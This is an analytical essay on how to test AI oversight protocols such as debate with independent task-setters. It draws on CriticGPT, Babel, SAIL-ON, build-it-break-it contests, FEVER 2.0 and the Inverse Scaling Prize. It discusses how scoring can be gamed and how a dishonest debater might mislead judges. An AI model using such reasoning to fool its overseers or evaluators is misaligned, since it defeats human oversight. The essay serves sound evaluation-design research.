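In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques computer code by pointing out problems. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review.

The contractors could see the critic's output while they worked. McAleese and colleagues asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. Even when followed, the rule allowed many bugs that the critic usually found. If a critic catches a bug 80% of the time, the chance that it misses at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Searching for bugs that the critic missed still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

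McAleese and colleagues replaced the critic twice during data collection, so the contractors faced ChatGPT at some points and early versions of CriticGPT at others. As in the rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, new failures went into the training data for a stronger model. The researchers held back some of the planted bugs for testing.

They compared the models with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took around 50 minutes per review. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who had written each review preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time.

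CriticGPT's lead was smaller on natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a human rater had already noticed. On these bugs, raters preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. Natural bugs were generally less severe and easier for people to catch. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs, and without an extra search procedure it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare in that training data. The contractors' choice of bugs therefore affected both what the critic learned and how good it appeared.

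A third set of cases came from ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read its criticism and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without criticisms, a second person gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so reading the criticism doesn't explain the whole difference.

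The least favourable result came from a test with a known right answer. For difficult programming-contest problems, McAleese and colleagues paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Criticism from an early critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to get each pair but only one criticism per solution. Of all their experiments, this one comes closest to testing an oversight protocol, because it measured whether the judge reached the right verdict. The others mostly measured whether a review mentioned a bug or whether people liked it.

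The contractors had more freedom than the volunteers in the physics debates, since they could choose which bugs to insert and where. But they worked for the developer, OpenAI, on short pieces of mostly Python code from its own data. They also rated criticisms of the code they had just altered, including one made from their own notes, and they tended to score that one too generously. For the final comparison with human reviewers, McAleese and colleagues made sure nobody rated their own review.

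An independent task-setter could have picked large programs with many files, or bugs that real users discovered months after release. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test bugs spread across many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain. The task-setter could also have kept whole types of bug out of the training data, to see whether the critic could find problems the contractors had never thought to plant.

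## What happens when a sponsor picks a whole domain and announces it late?

If a sponsor picks the whole domain and reveals it shortly before the test, developers have little time to adapt their protocol to that domain. US research agencies have tested translation, speech search and game-playing systems this way, though none of these was an oversight protocol.

### Hindi in a month

At 10:55 p.m. California time on June 1, 2003, a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, told research teams by email that their language would be Hindi. Teams at 11 American sites and one British site had until July 1 to build tools for searching and translating it, according to USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school. *Rapid-Response Machine Translation for Unexpected Languages* (Oard and Och, 2003) explains that DARPA wanted to find out how quickly researchers could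 deploy the language technology it was funding.

The teams started with no Hindi tools and ended with search, question answering and four separately developed translation systems. Almost every Hindi website encoded its letters differently, which was one of the main obstacles. Several teams wrote conversion software and shared it with the rest. In a test of competing oversight protocols, this kind of sharing would make it harder to tell which protocol had adapted well.

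Eleven institutions had rehearsed in March by collecting material in Cebuano, a Philippine language, for ten days. Oard and Och trained a translation system on the results, which included a Bible, a scanned dictionary and the newsletter of the Philippine Communist Party. It scored 10.2% on the word-matching metric BLEU. The untranslated text scored 4.6%, because Cebuano uses many English words. Oard and Och point out that no particular BLEU score showed a translation to be useful. The rehearsal showed that a rough system was possible, but they couldn't tell how much the short notice had hurt the results because they had no comparison with a language known in advance.

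### Babel's yearly surprise

Babel was a larger programme that ran from March 2012 to November 2016. Its sponsor was IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence. Teams built systems to find every place where someone says a given word in recorded phone calls. Each year they worked on several practice languages and then received a surprise language. Harper (2011), in *Babel*, planned for the deadline to get shorter each time:

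| Period | Practice languages | Time to build a system for the surprise language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 weeks |
| 2 | 5 | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 6 | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 7 | 1 week |

The minimum score was 0.3 in every period. For each search word, the score is

1 − (share of occurrences missed + 999.9 × false-alarm rate)

and the final score is the average over all the words. The false-alarm rate is roughly the number of false alarms divided by the number of seconds of speech. Suppose people say a word four times in 10 hours of recordings, and a system finds three of them but also raises two false alarms. It has missed 25%, and its false-alarm rate is about 2 in 36,000, so it scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.06) = 0.69. A system that reports nothing scores 0.

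Mary Harper managed the programme and chose the languages. *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*, by Rubino, lists the criteria, which included grammar, sound system, number of speakers and whether people could collect recordings safely. IARPA strongly preferred languages that nobody on the teams spoke, and it didn't let the teams buy in language expertise.

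The US standards institute, NIST, ran the tests. In 2016, teams could download the encrypted surprise-language data from July 18 but couldn't open it until NIST sent a password on July 20, according to NIST's *OpenKWS16 Evaluation* (2016). They had a week to build a system. NIST then released the test recordings and search words the same way, and teams had another week to submit their results.

The teams received 80 hours of training recordings, half of them transcribed, and data packs for 24 earlier languages. NIST's *KWS15 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2015), which set the previous year's rules, required teams to declare whether they had used only the surprise language's own pack, packs for other Babel languages, or outside material as well. It barred them from listening to the test recordings or writing pronunciations by hand.

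### How the surprise languages compared

Harper's *The Babel Program and Low Resource Speech Technology* reports that teams in the first period practised on Cantonese, Pashto, Tagalog and Turkish, and that the surprise language was Vietnamese. Three of the four teams reached the target in all five languages.

Reaching the same minimum doesn't mean they did equally well, and Harper found Vietnamese "somewhat challenging". The transcripts marked syllables but not where words began and ended, and the pronunciation list covered many dialects. Vietnamese was also a late replacement for Assamese, because of a problem with the Assamese recordings. Any gap between Vietnamese and the practice languages could therefore come from the short notice, the language or the data.

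Some methods carried over well. The team led by the company BBN had the best official result on Vietnamese. *Score Normalization and System Combination for Improved Keyword Spotting* (Karakos, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) reports that two of the team's techniques improved results in all five languages, sometimes by 8 to 10 points out of 100. One put the scores for different search words on a common scale, and the other merged the results of several systems.

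Rubino says the teams eventually proved that one week was enough to build an effective search system. By then they had years of practice on the same task, so only the language was new. They had also adapted their methods to the deadline. In *Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting*, Gales, Knill and Ragni (2017) report that a language model for Pashto took 125 hours to train, which they considered impractical for a surprise language. A faster method took 10.7 hours and gave almost the same search score, 0.486 compared with 0.487.

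An outsider may also misjudge which domains will be hard. MIRACL, a later contest in multilingual text search, added German and Yoruba as surprise languages with no training data. *Extending English IR methods to multi-lingual IR* (2023) reports that one team's multilingual models did very poorly on German, even though it had one of the largest document collections in the contest. The same team did well on Yoruba, which had the smallest collection, by translating into English first.

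Babel's successor, MATERIAL, began in 2017 and came closer to testing oversight. Its systems searched foreign-language documents and summarized the results in English, and online workers used the summaries to judge whether each document was relevant. Rubino explains that good summaries helped the workers reject documents the search had returned by mistake, while poor ones led them to reject relevant documents too. Like debate judges who can't see the story, the workers depended on a machine's account, though these systems had no incentive to mislead them.

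Swahili and Tagalog were the first practice languages, and Somali was the surprise language. Reducing words to their stems helped with Swahili and Somali but not Tagalog, while removing vowels helped with Tagalog and hurt the other two. A team that had practised only on Tagalog would have made the wrong choice for Somali on both techniques.

### SAIL-ON: changing the rules during the game

In March 2019, DARPA invited proposals for a programme on AI systems that can handle unexpected situations. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) criticised existing research because the people who developed the solutions also created the novelty used to test them. SAIL-ON gave these jobs to different teams. Some wrote software that generates novel situations, others built systems to cope with them, and a government team independently checked the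 results. The programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020).

DARPA defined novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption about agents, their environment or how they interact. The programme's researchers sorted novelties into eight levels, which *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. DARPA told the generator teams to make changes that developers couldn't easily predict.

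*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how this worked in Monopoly. Boardwalk and Park Place are normally the only two blue properties, and a player must own both before building on either. If the evaluators turn Boardwalk lime green, it becomes a group of its own, and its owner can build on it immediately. If they turn both properties green, the colour is new but nothing important has changed.

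Each test was a series of games. The first few followed the normal rules and provided a baseline. The change then took effect at a point the developers didn't know, such as the tenth game of 40, and lasted until the end. The agent had to signal when it noticed a change and adapt while playing, because it wasn't allowed to go offline and retrain.

The evaluators kept their novelty generator secret but published another one for practice. They drew on a library of about 45 to 50 novelties and occasionally released a few used ones so that teams could learn from them. Kejriwal and Thomas acknowledge that the test also relied on good faith, because an agent could have detected a change from accidental clues in the software, and the developers had to agree not to exploit them.

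*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives results for one agent, which played 100 games per trial against three simple programmed opponents. Four equally good players would each win 25% of the time.

| Change to the game | Agent's win rate | Best competing team's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Attributes, such as colours or prices (medium difficulty) | 94.4% | 68.5% |
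| Representation, such as the board's layout (hard) | 81.6% | 67.7% |
| New classes of object (hard) | 28.9% | 43.2% |

The agent was better than its competitors at the normal game but worse when the evaluators added difficult new kinds of object. Some other changes made winning easier, so testing only one change could have made the agent look excellent or barely better than its opponents, depending on the change.

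The share of tests that contain a change also affects detection scores. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues found in *OpenMIND* that false alarms improved their detection score because so many trials contained novelty. When they removed a detector that fired almost at random in one game, the agent raised fewer false alarms but also correctly detected fewer changes. Debate judges who expect trick questions could improve their scores in the same way.

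### Choices for an oversight test

Organisers would have to decide whether to publish a list of eligible domains. A list lets authors object to domains outside their scope statement, which is their account of where the protocol should work, but it also lets them prepare for every domain on it. With five domains and five months' notice, they could spend a month on each, and the late announcement would hardly matter. Babel's goal covered any human language, and Harper counted more than 7,000, so teams couldn't rehearse them all. An oversight test could make preparation similarly difficult by keeping the list secret and publishing only general conditions, such as requiring questions to have answers that experts can confirm.

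The choice is harder to keep secret when preparation takes a long time, and Harper's collectors needed roughly two years for their first seven languages. An organiser who prepares several domains and draws one at random at the last moment limits the damage from a leak and has a replacement if something goes wrong, as it did with Assamese. A random draw also stops the sponsor from adjusting the difficulty. Babel's manager could use earlier results to predict how teams would do on possible future languages. Choosing languages with such predictions in hand is useful for developing technology but could bias an estimate of how well it works.

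The limit on adaptation should depend on how the protocol will be used. If its developers will adjust it for each new domain, they should get a fixed period to do so, as in Babel. If it will run on a mixture of domains with nobody watching for changes, the domain should change partway through the evaluation without warning, as in SAIL-ON.

A deadline alone limits tuning less than it did in 2016, because AI agents can now do much of the work, as they did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. Organisers would need to limit computing and judges' time as well. Even then, the domain would probably be less new to the debaters than to everyone else, because the debaters, as language models, have trained on text about so many subjects. The late announcement would mainly test the judges' training, their instructions and the tools for checking evidence.

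Organisers should run a familiar domain alongside the new one, with judges from the same pool. If accuracy is low in both, the judges may be weak or the software faulty. If it is low only in the new domain, the protocol has probably adapted badly or the domain is harder.

### A hypothetical example: from stories to code review

Suppose researchers have developed a debate protocol on reading comprehension, with the story hidden from the judge. This example and all its numbers are hypothetical. The test goes as follows:

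1. The authors give the organisers a final copy of the debaters, rules and judge instructions.
2. The organisers draw code review from a sealed list of 12 domains. Each item is a short program with a description of what it should do. One debater argues that the program works and the other that it doesn't. The organisers already know the answer from thorough testing.
3. The authors get 50 practice items, seven days and 40 hours of judges' time. They may change the instructions and the evidence tools but may not retrain the debaters.
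4. A comparison group of judges practises for the same 40 hours without debates, since practice alone could improve accuracy.
5. Both groups judge new code-review items and new reading-comprehension questions.

On the first day, the authors find that their software can check quotations from a program, but an accurate quotation doesn't show what the program does. They add a tool that lets a debater choose an input and show the judge the output. This tool gives more help to a debater who correctly says a program is faulty than to one who correctly says a program works, because one wrong output proves a fault but no number of correct outputs proves that the program always works. Judges may therefore start rejecting good code.

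Forty hours is enough for 160 practice debates of 15 minutes each. If the authors try one set of instructions in half of the debates and another set in the rest, and accuracy is around 75%, chance alone gives the measured difference in accuracy a standard deviation of about 7 points. They could spot a serious failure but couldn't reliably choose between versions that differ by 3 or 4 points.

Suppose the final test, with 200 verdicts behind each percentage, gives these results:

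| Domain | Judges without debate | Judges with debate | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 60% | 84% | 24 points |
| Code review | 62% | 70% | 8 points |

If the verdicts are independent, the 95% margin of error on the code-review gain is about 9 points, so debate may not have helped there. The gain is 16 points smaller than in reading comprehension, with a margin of about 13, so debate probably helps less with code review. Reducing the margin on the code-review gain to 4 points would take about 1,070 verdicts with debate and as many without. The debates alone would take nearly 270 hours to judge.

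The organisers could then give the authors three more months and retest the protocol on new code-review items. If the gain rose to 20 points, the one-week limit would probably explain most of the earlier shortfall. If it stayed near 8, the cause would more likely be the domain or the protocol's rules. Babel's teams kept submitting Vietnamese results after the official test, so a sponsor could make this comparison without preparing another domain.

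## How can outsiders be rewarded for real failures and not for bad tasks?

A sponsor who picks the domain still needs people to write difficult items for it, and how the sponsor pays them affects what they write. If writers earn $10 for each wrong verdict, the quickest way to make money is to submit questions whose official answers are wrong or ambiguous. They can also submit questions outside the protocol's intended use, such as a medical diagnosis for a protocol designed for short stories.

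Paying $10 for each question that checkers accept causes the opposite problem. Easy questions are the quickest to write and checkers seldom reject them, so the organisers could end up with a large set of valid questions that expose no failures.

Contest organisers in software security and language technology have tried several ways to reward outsiders for finding real failures and not for submitting bad tasks. Their contests tested programs, text classifiers, fact-checkers and language models, so applying the results to oversight protocols is an inference.

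### Build It, Break It, Fix It

Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, describe a security contest with three phases of about two weeks each:

1. Builders write a program to a published specification, such as a bank and a cash machine that communicate over a network. They earn points for correctness and speed.
2. Breakers read the builders' source code and submit test cases that expose bugs.
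3. Builders fix the bugs. If one fix deals with several test cases, those cases count as a single bug.

The organisers' software ran every test case on both the builder's program and the organisers' own reference version, and accepted the test only if the reference passed and the builder's program failed. In the spring 2015 contest, this check rejected 15,314 of 24,796 test cases, or 62%. Breakers could also earn points by showing that the reference was wrong. In an oversight contest, the answer key would play the same role as the reference, and organisers could pay for corrections to it.

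A breaker earned 25 points for an ordinary bug, 50 for a crash caused by unsafe use of memory and 100 for a security flaw, and the builder lost the same amount. Teams that found the same bug split the points. Ruef and colleagues also limited how many test cases a team could submit against each program. Breakers therefore had little to gain from reporting one easy bug many times or reporting a bug that other teams had also found.

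Even so, most of the breakers' points in spring 2015 came from ordinary bugs. For the autumn contest, the organisers cut the limit on these from ten per program to five and set a problem with a simpler interface. Teams then found an average of about four more security flaws each. The new problem also gave attackers more ways in, so the lower limit may explain only part of the increase.

### Minimal pairs

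In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) adapted the contest for language technology as Build It Break It, The Language Edition. Its two tasks were to decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and to answer questions about who did what in a sentence.

Builders made their systems and ran them on sample sentences. Breakers looked at the answers, then took other real sentences and made a small change to each. Each original and its altered version formed a minimal pair, two items that differ in one specific respect. The builders then ran their systems on all the pairs.

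A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. For example, a system might correctly label "I love this movie!" as positive but label "I'm mad for this movie!" as negative. The correct label shows that the system can classify a sentence of this kind, and the wrong one suggests that "mad" misled it.

The breaker's score was the average, over all systems, of

system's accuracy on ordinary sentences × share of the breaker's pairs that broke it

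Breakers got more credit for defeating more accurate systems. If 30% of a team's pairs broke a system with 80% accuracy, the team got 0.8 × 30 = 24 points for that system. To get the same score from a system with 60% accuracy, the team had to break it with 40% of its pairs.

The pairs broke the six film-review systems at similar rates, from 24.4% to 28.6%. The breakers' scores varied much more:

| Breaker | Score |
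| --- | --- |
| Utrecht University | 31.2 |
| Ohio State University | 28.7 |
| University of Melbourne | 19.3 |
| VTeX, a company in Vilnius | 7.5 |

The top two teams targeted particular features of language, such as sarcasm and comparison. The other two relied mainly on software to generate their changes.

The breaking rate can make a bad system look better than it is, because a system that gets both sentences in a pair wrong doesn't count as broken on that pair. The system with the lowest F1 score on the breakers' sentences, 0.457, broke on 26.0% of pairs, while one with a higher F1 score, 0.490, broke on 28.6%.

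The breakers also supplied the labels, and Ettinger and colleagues later found some of them questionable. One pair began with a reviewer calling a film "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive)" and "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The breakers changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" and labelled the result positive. All six systems still labelled it negative. Ettinger and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the systems, but many people would probably also read the edited version as negative. The breakers got credit for the pair whether or not their label was right. For future contests, Ettinger and colleagues suggest checking labels with outside workers, perhaps only when a builder or another breaker objects.

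Minimal pairs would be harder to use with human judges, because each version needs a different judge. If judges are wrong on a random 10% of items, exactly one of the two judges will be wrong on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs, and those pairs will appear to break the protocol even if the change makes no difference. Organisers could measure this rate by giving some identical questions to two judges and counting how often exactly one is wrong.

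### Potency and resilience

FEVER 2.0 was a build-and-break contest for fact-checking systems. A system received a claim and had to determine whether Wikipedia supported it, refuted it or didn't contain enough information. One claim was "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is false because D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it. If a system answered "supported" or "refuted", it also had to find the sentences that proved its answer. The FEVER score is the share of claims on which a system answers correctly and, where necessary, finds complete evidence.

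Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, proposed three measures for the contest:

potency = average over all systems of (1 − FEVER score on the breaker's accepted claims)

adjusted potency = share of the breaker's claims accepted × potency

resilience = a system's FEVER score on the accepted claims from all breakers

The organisers accepted a claim only if it was grammatical, had the right label and followed the contest's guidelines. Suppose one breaker has a potency of 0.70 but the organisers accept only 60% of its claims. Its adjusted potency is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. A second breaker with a potency of 0.50 and 95% of its claims accepted has an adjusted potency of 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475, so it ranks higher.

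Adjusted potency is the verified error rate from Dynabench, averaged over several systems. As an incentive, it has the same limitation, because a rejected claim scores zero, just like a valid claim that fools nobody. Suppose a breaker has room for one more claim. A doubtful claim that has a 50% chance of acceptance and would fool every system scores 0.5 on average. A sound claim that fools 40% of the systems scores 0.4, so the breaker should submit the doubtful one.

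Organisers could deduct points for rejected claims. If a claim that fools every system earns one point and a rejected claim loses *d* points, submitting a claim is worthwhile only if its probability of acceptance is greater than *d*/(1 + *d*). That probability must be above 50% if the deduction is one point, and above 75% if it is three. But a large deduction would discourage specialists from submitting questions on which other experts might disagree, and oversight protocols most need testing on these questions.

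Breakers could also earn money from judges' chance mistakes. If a debate protocol gives the wrong verdict on 5% of ordinary questions, someone who submits 1,000 such questions will be paid for about 50 failures. Organisers could pay only for failures above the ordinary rate, or only for those that a second judge repeats.

### What happened in FEVER 2.0

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. Each breaker could submit up to 1,000 claims, with equal numbers of "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The organisers needed this limit because they checked the claims themselves. Breakers could try out 50 claims at a time, twice a day, on eight systems.

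The results paper uses "potency" for what Thorne and Vlachos had called adjusted potency. Dividing it by the acceptance rate gives the unadjusted figure:

| Breaker | Claims accepted | Unadjusted potency | Adjusted potency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TMLab | 84.8% | 78.8% | 66.8% |
| CUNLP | 81.4% | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.7% | 79.6% | 51.5% |
| Organisers' simple baseline | 82.3% | 60.3% | 49.7% |

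NbAuzDrLqg would have come first without the adjustment but came third with it. Some of its attack types didn't meet the guidelines. A fifth team, Papelo, had an adjusted potency of 64.8%, but the organisers disqualified it because all its claims belonged to the "not enough information" class.

The scores also depended on what counted as a failure. TMLab rewrote some Wikipedia sentences in words borrowed from other texts. On the nine such claims in the analysis, the systems gave the right label 43% of the time but scored zero because none found complete evidence. Organisers of an oversight contest would similarly need to decide whether a judge who reaches the right verdict for a bad reason has failed. They should decide this before the breakers start, because the answer affects what the breakers will look for.

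Papelo's fact-checking system was the most resilient, at 37.3%, even though its FEVER score on the ordinary test, 57.4%, was the second-lowest of the eight. The system with the best ordinary score, 68.5%, had a resilience of 35.8%. The ordinary test would not have identified the most resilient system, although the top three were within two points of each other on resilience.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

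Organisers can also pay for a whole dataset instead of counting failures. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)* invited outsiders to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It also raised the question of whether such crowdsourcing might let third parties check powerful systems before release. The contest ran from June 27 to October 27, 2022, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*. It offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000.

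The rules excluded tasks that simply told a model to write propaganda or hate speech, because the organisers already expected larger models to do this more effectively. Each dataset needed at least 300 examples. According to McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, reviewers considered six criteria:

- **Strength:** how steadily performance falls as models get larger.
- **Generality:** whether this happens in different families of models, including private ones that entrants couldn't test.
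- **Importance:** whether the failure could harm someone or helps explain where models go wrong.
- **Novelty:** whether the result is new and surprising.
- **Coverage:** whether the examples represent the whole task described.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the effect appears when someone rebuilds the task from its description.

Requiring generality and reproducibility makes it harder to win with a handpicked dataset. An entrant could write 10,000 questions, test them on public models and keep the 300 that happened to show the right trend. The trend would probably be weaker on a private model, and weaker still on new questions written from the same description. For an oversight protocol, organisers could keep some judges and debaters private and write new questions from each breaker's description.

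McKenzie and colleagues also paid workers to check the answers, because reversing the answer key of a simple true-or-false test would almost certainly make larger models look worse. The workers agreed with the answer key on 98% to 100% of the examples they checked from each winning task.

The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds, and entrants could use feedback from the first to improve their tasks for the second. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prizes. They thought many tasks showed the effect, but that entrants hadn't made a strong enough case that it mattered in the real world. At $5,000 each, the awards came to $55,000 of the $250,000 on offer. The high standards kept the organisers from paying large sums for trivial failures, but an entrant who needed months to demonstrate a serious one would have risked earning little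 or nothing for the work.

In one winning task, Memo Trap, the correct answer was a quotation that began "Absence makes the heart grow" and ended in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose the familiar ending, "fonder". Another, Hindsight Neglect, gave ten examples of bets, each labeled as a good or bad decision. All the bets with good odds had won and all those with bad odds had lost. The last question described a bet with bad odds that won.

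The official answer was that this bet was a bad decision, and the human checkers agreed every time. But the ten examples also fit the rule "a bet is a good decision if it wins", so someone could argue that a model using that rule had learned correctly from them. The checkers' agreement doesn't settle whether the task was a fair test. In a third winning task, Modus Tollens, the correct answer to every question was "Yes". McKenzie and colleagues think this imbalance is probably why models usually scored close to 100% or 0%.

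### What later happened to the winning tasks

Larger models soon reversed many of the trends. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested all 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose as models grew on six tasks, and rose throughout on one. Only four tasks showed inverse scaling, and adding one solved example to the prompt removed the steady decline on those four.

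Wei and colleagues warn that the tasks weren't solved, because the largest model often did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but worse than chance on Memo Trap.

Researchers have kept using the tasks for other purposes. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) used ten to track how models' abilities change during training. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tried the prize tasks on models that reason before answering. Longer reasoning seldom made the models worse, so the researchers had to write new tasks to find clear examples of that problem. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) still found the original effect in all four families of image-and-text models it tested, although in 87% of the affected combinations of family and subtask, accuracy didn't fall steadily with size.

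The prizewinners found real failures in the models of 2022, but most of the trends didn't continue. A failure in an oversight protocol might similarly disappear with a better judge or return with a more persuasive debater. Organisers should record which models and rules each failure applies to, and pay someone to rerun the items when the models or rules change.

### Getting builders to take part

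Breakers need systems to test, and the 2017 language contest had trouble attracting builders. Nobody outside the organising team built a system for the question-answering task, so the organisers supplied one. For the film reviews, they received two systems from the University of Melbourne and one from the researcher Kyunghyun Cho, and added three of their own. Cho's system, which he designed as a naive baseline and called Strawman, had the highest F1 score of the six on the breakers' sentences.

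Ettinger and colleagues blame the short timetable, which required builders to run their systems twice, and think people may also have been reluctant to submit work for others to break. They suggest allowing anonymous entries.

Builders who do enter may not bother with repairs. In the 2015 security contests, builders could recover points by showing that several bug reports had the same cause, but many teams fixed nothing. Fixes covered only 24% of accepted reports in spring and 39% in autumn. Ruef and colleagues suspect that teams far behind the leaders had given up on winning, and that many students needed only a minimum score to pass their course. Without fixes, nobody could tell how many different bugs a program had, so the organisers couldn't use the resilience scores to compare quality. They suggest giving every team a prize in proportion to its final score. FEVER 2.0 had only one fixer,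 CUNLP, whose resilience rose from 32.9% to 36.6%.

Authors of an oversight protocol have similar reasons to stay away. Entering takes time, and a published list of failures could make their method look worse than a rival that nobody has attacked. Several things might help:

- **Attacking several protocols with the same items.** Authors would then have a comparison, and readers could see whether a weakness was specific to one method. The organisers should include ordinary items too.
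- **Paying for repairs.** Authors could receive money for each type of failure they fix, confirmed on new items, even if they have no chance of winning.
- **Anonymity.** This would be harder than for a text classifier, because other researchers may recognise a protocol from its rules. The organisers could still let authors withhold their names, provided they publish every result. If authors could withdraw after a bad result, the published results would make the protocols look too good.
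- **Entering published protocols without waiting for their authors.** The organisers of both language contests tested existing systems in this way. It requires the full rules, prompts and models, and the authors should have a chance to check that the organisers have set up the protocol correctly.

A funder could also make entry a condition of a grant, much as Babel's teams had to face a surprise language every year.

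### Friendly breakers

Protocol authors may be more willing to enter if they know the breakers, but a breaker who is a friend might avoid the most damaging tests. Ruef and colleagues argue that their scoring discourages this, because a builder loses points by revealing a bug and a breaker loses points by hiding one. The argument works only if each side cares mainly about its own score, and in a small research field, a breaker may care more about a colleague's reputation, a future job or a shared grant.

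A friend can help without cheating on any individual item. In the results of FEVER 2.0, resilience is the average of a system's scores on the different breakers' claims, weighted by how many of each breaker's claims the organisers accepted. Suppose three serious breakers each have 85% of their claims accepted, and a system scores 20% on each set. Its resilience is 20%. A friendly fourth breaker then submits claims that are all valid but easy for this system, and it scores 95% on them. Its resilience becomes

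(3 × 0.85 × 20% + 1 × 95%) ÷ (3 × 0.85 + 1) ≈ 41%

The friend would do badly in the breakers' contest but would have doubled the system's score. Publishing each breaker's result separately would make this easy to spot.

A team that enters in more than one role can also influence its own result. CUNLP built a fact-checking system, attacked all the systems with claims about dates and claims that needed evidence from several articles, and then improved its own system on those two kinds of claims. The rules allowed this, and it may have produced a better system. But CUNLP's claims were also part of the test, and the published gain in resilience combines results on those claims with results on other teams' claims. Organisers could leave a team's own items out of its score.

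An eligibility rule can exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* for a question-writing prize bar employees and current contractors of the sponsor, Scale AI, from winning. An oversight contest could extend the bar to the protocol authors' colleagues and recent co-authors.

Excluding everyone who works on similar protocols would probably be a mistake. In the security contests, breakers who had also built a successful entry found about five more security flaws than those who hadn't, after adjusting for team size and contest. Part of the difference may come from general programming skill, but building a similar system probably also teaches people where to look.

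Recruiting more breakers also limits the damage a friendly one can do. If five independent teams each have a 30% chance of finding a particular failure, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A sixth team that keeps quiet about the failure then does little to help its friends. Where teams that report the same failure split the reward, the sixth team's silence also leaves more money for the others.

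## Who decides whether a chosen task was fair?

When a protocol fails on an outsider's question, its developers may object that the question was unfair. Sometimes they will be right, but if they rule on their own objections, they can dismiss any failure. If the task-setter rules instead, a good protocol can fail because of a bad answer key. The two sides could appeal to published criteria for a good debate task, but the developers of debate wrote those criteria.

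### Two lists of criteria

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list nine properties that they want in a debate task:

1. The experimenters know the true answer independently of the debate.
2. A false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the right one at the start.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete argument for the right answer is too long to fit in the debate.
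5. The judge can check some of the facts.
6. Nothing like tone of voice or hesitation gives the lying debater away.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically significant result.
8. The task tests a known human bias (optional).
9. The task resembles real work in a field such as science or ethics (ideally).

Irving and Askell doubt that one experiment can meet all nine criteria. They summarise the first two as "not too hard" and "not too easy", and note that any restriction on the type of question makes it harder to find enough questions. Realism also conflicts with most of the other criteria. In a game they built, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The debaters describe the picture and draw rectangles to show where things are, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel. The game has known answers, facts the judge can check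 and an endless supply of pictures, but it is nothing like the work people want to oversee. It also does badly on the sixth criterion, because a judge can ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is much harder for a human liar.

Barnes and colleagues, who ran the physics debates at OpenAI, wanted questions that smart, attentive judges often get wrong but debaters reliably get right. The experimenters had to understand each problem fairly well, and it couldn't have a simple, decisive argument or need much formal mathematics. The debaters had to be able to answer it from understanding and not just from observation, and anyone who understood it had to see that only one answer was right. Two of these requirements conflict, because a problem that confuses smart judges may also confuse the experimenters. Barnes and colleagues point out that experimenters can at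 least read about the problem and discuss it beforehand.

The developers were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because the cause of a failure is easier to find in a simple case. This is a good way to repair a protocol, but it left the developers to decide what "should work". Irving worked on both lists and Christiano on the second. Their choices didn't all favour debate. They left out formal mathematics because they were fairly confident that debate would succeed there, and they left out answers known only from observation because they didn't expect debate to succeed on them.

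### Doubtful answers, excluded tasks and impossible questions

In a label dispute, the official answer is in doubt. Barnes and colleagues discovered that several questions they had thought promising were underspecified. They noticed this only while preparing the dishonest side, when they found a reasonable case for a different answer.

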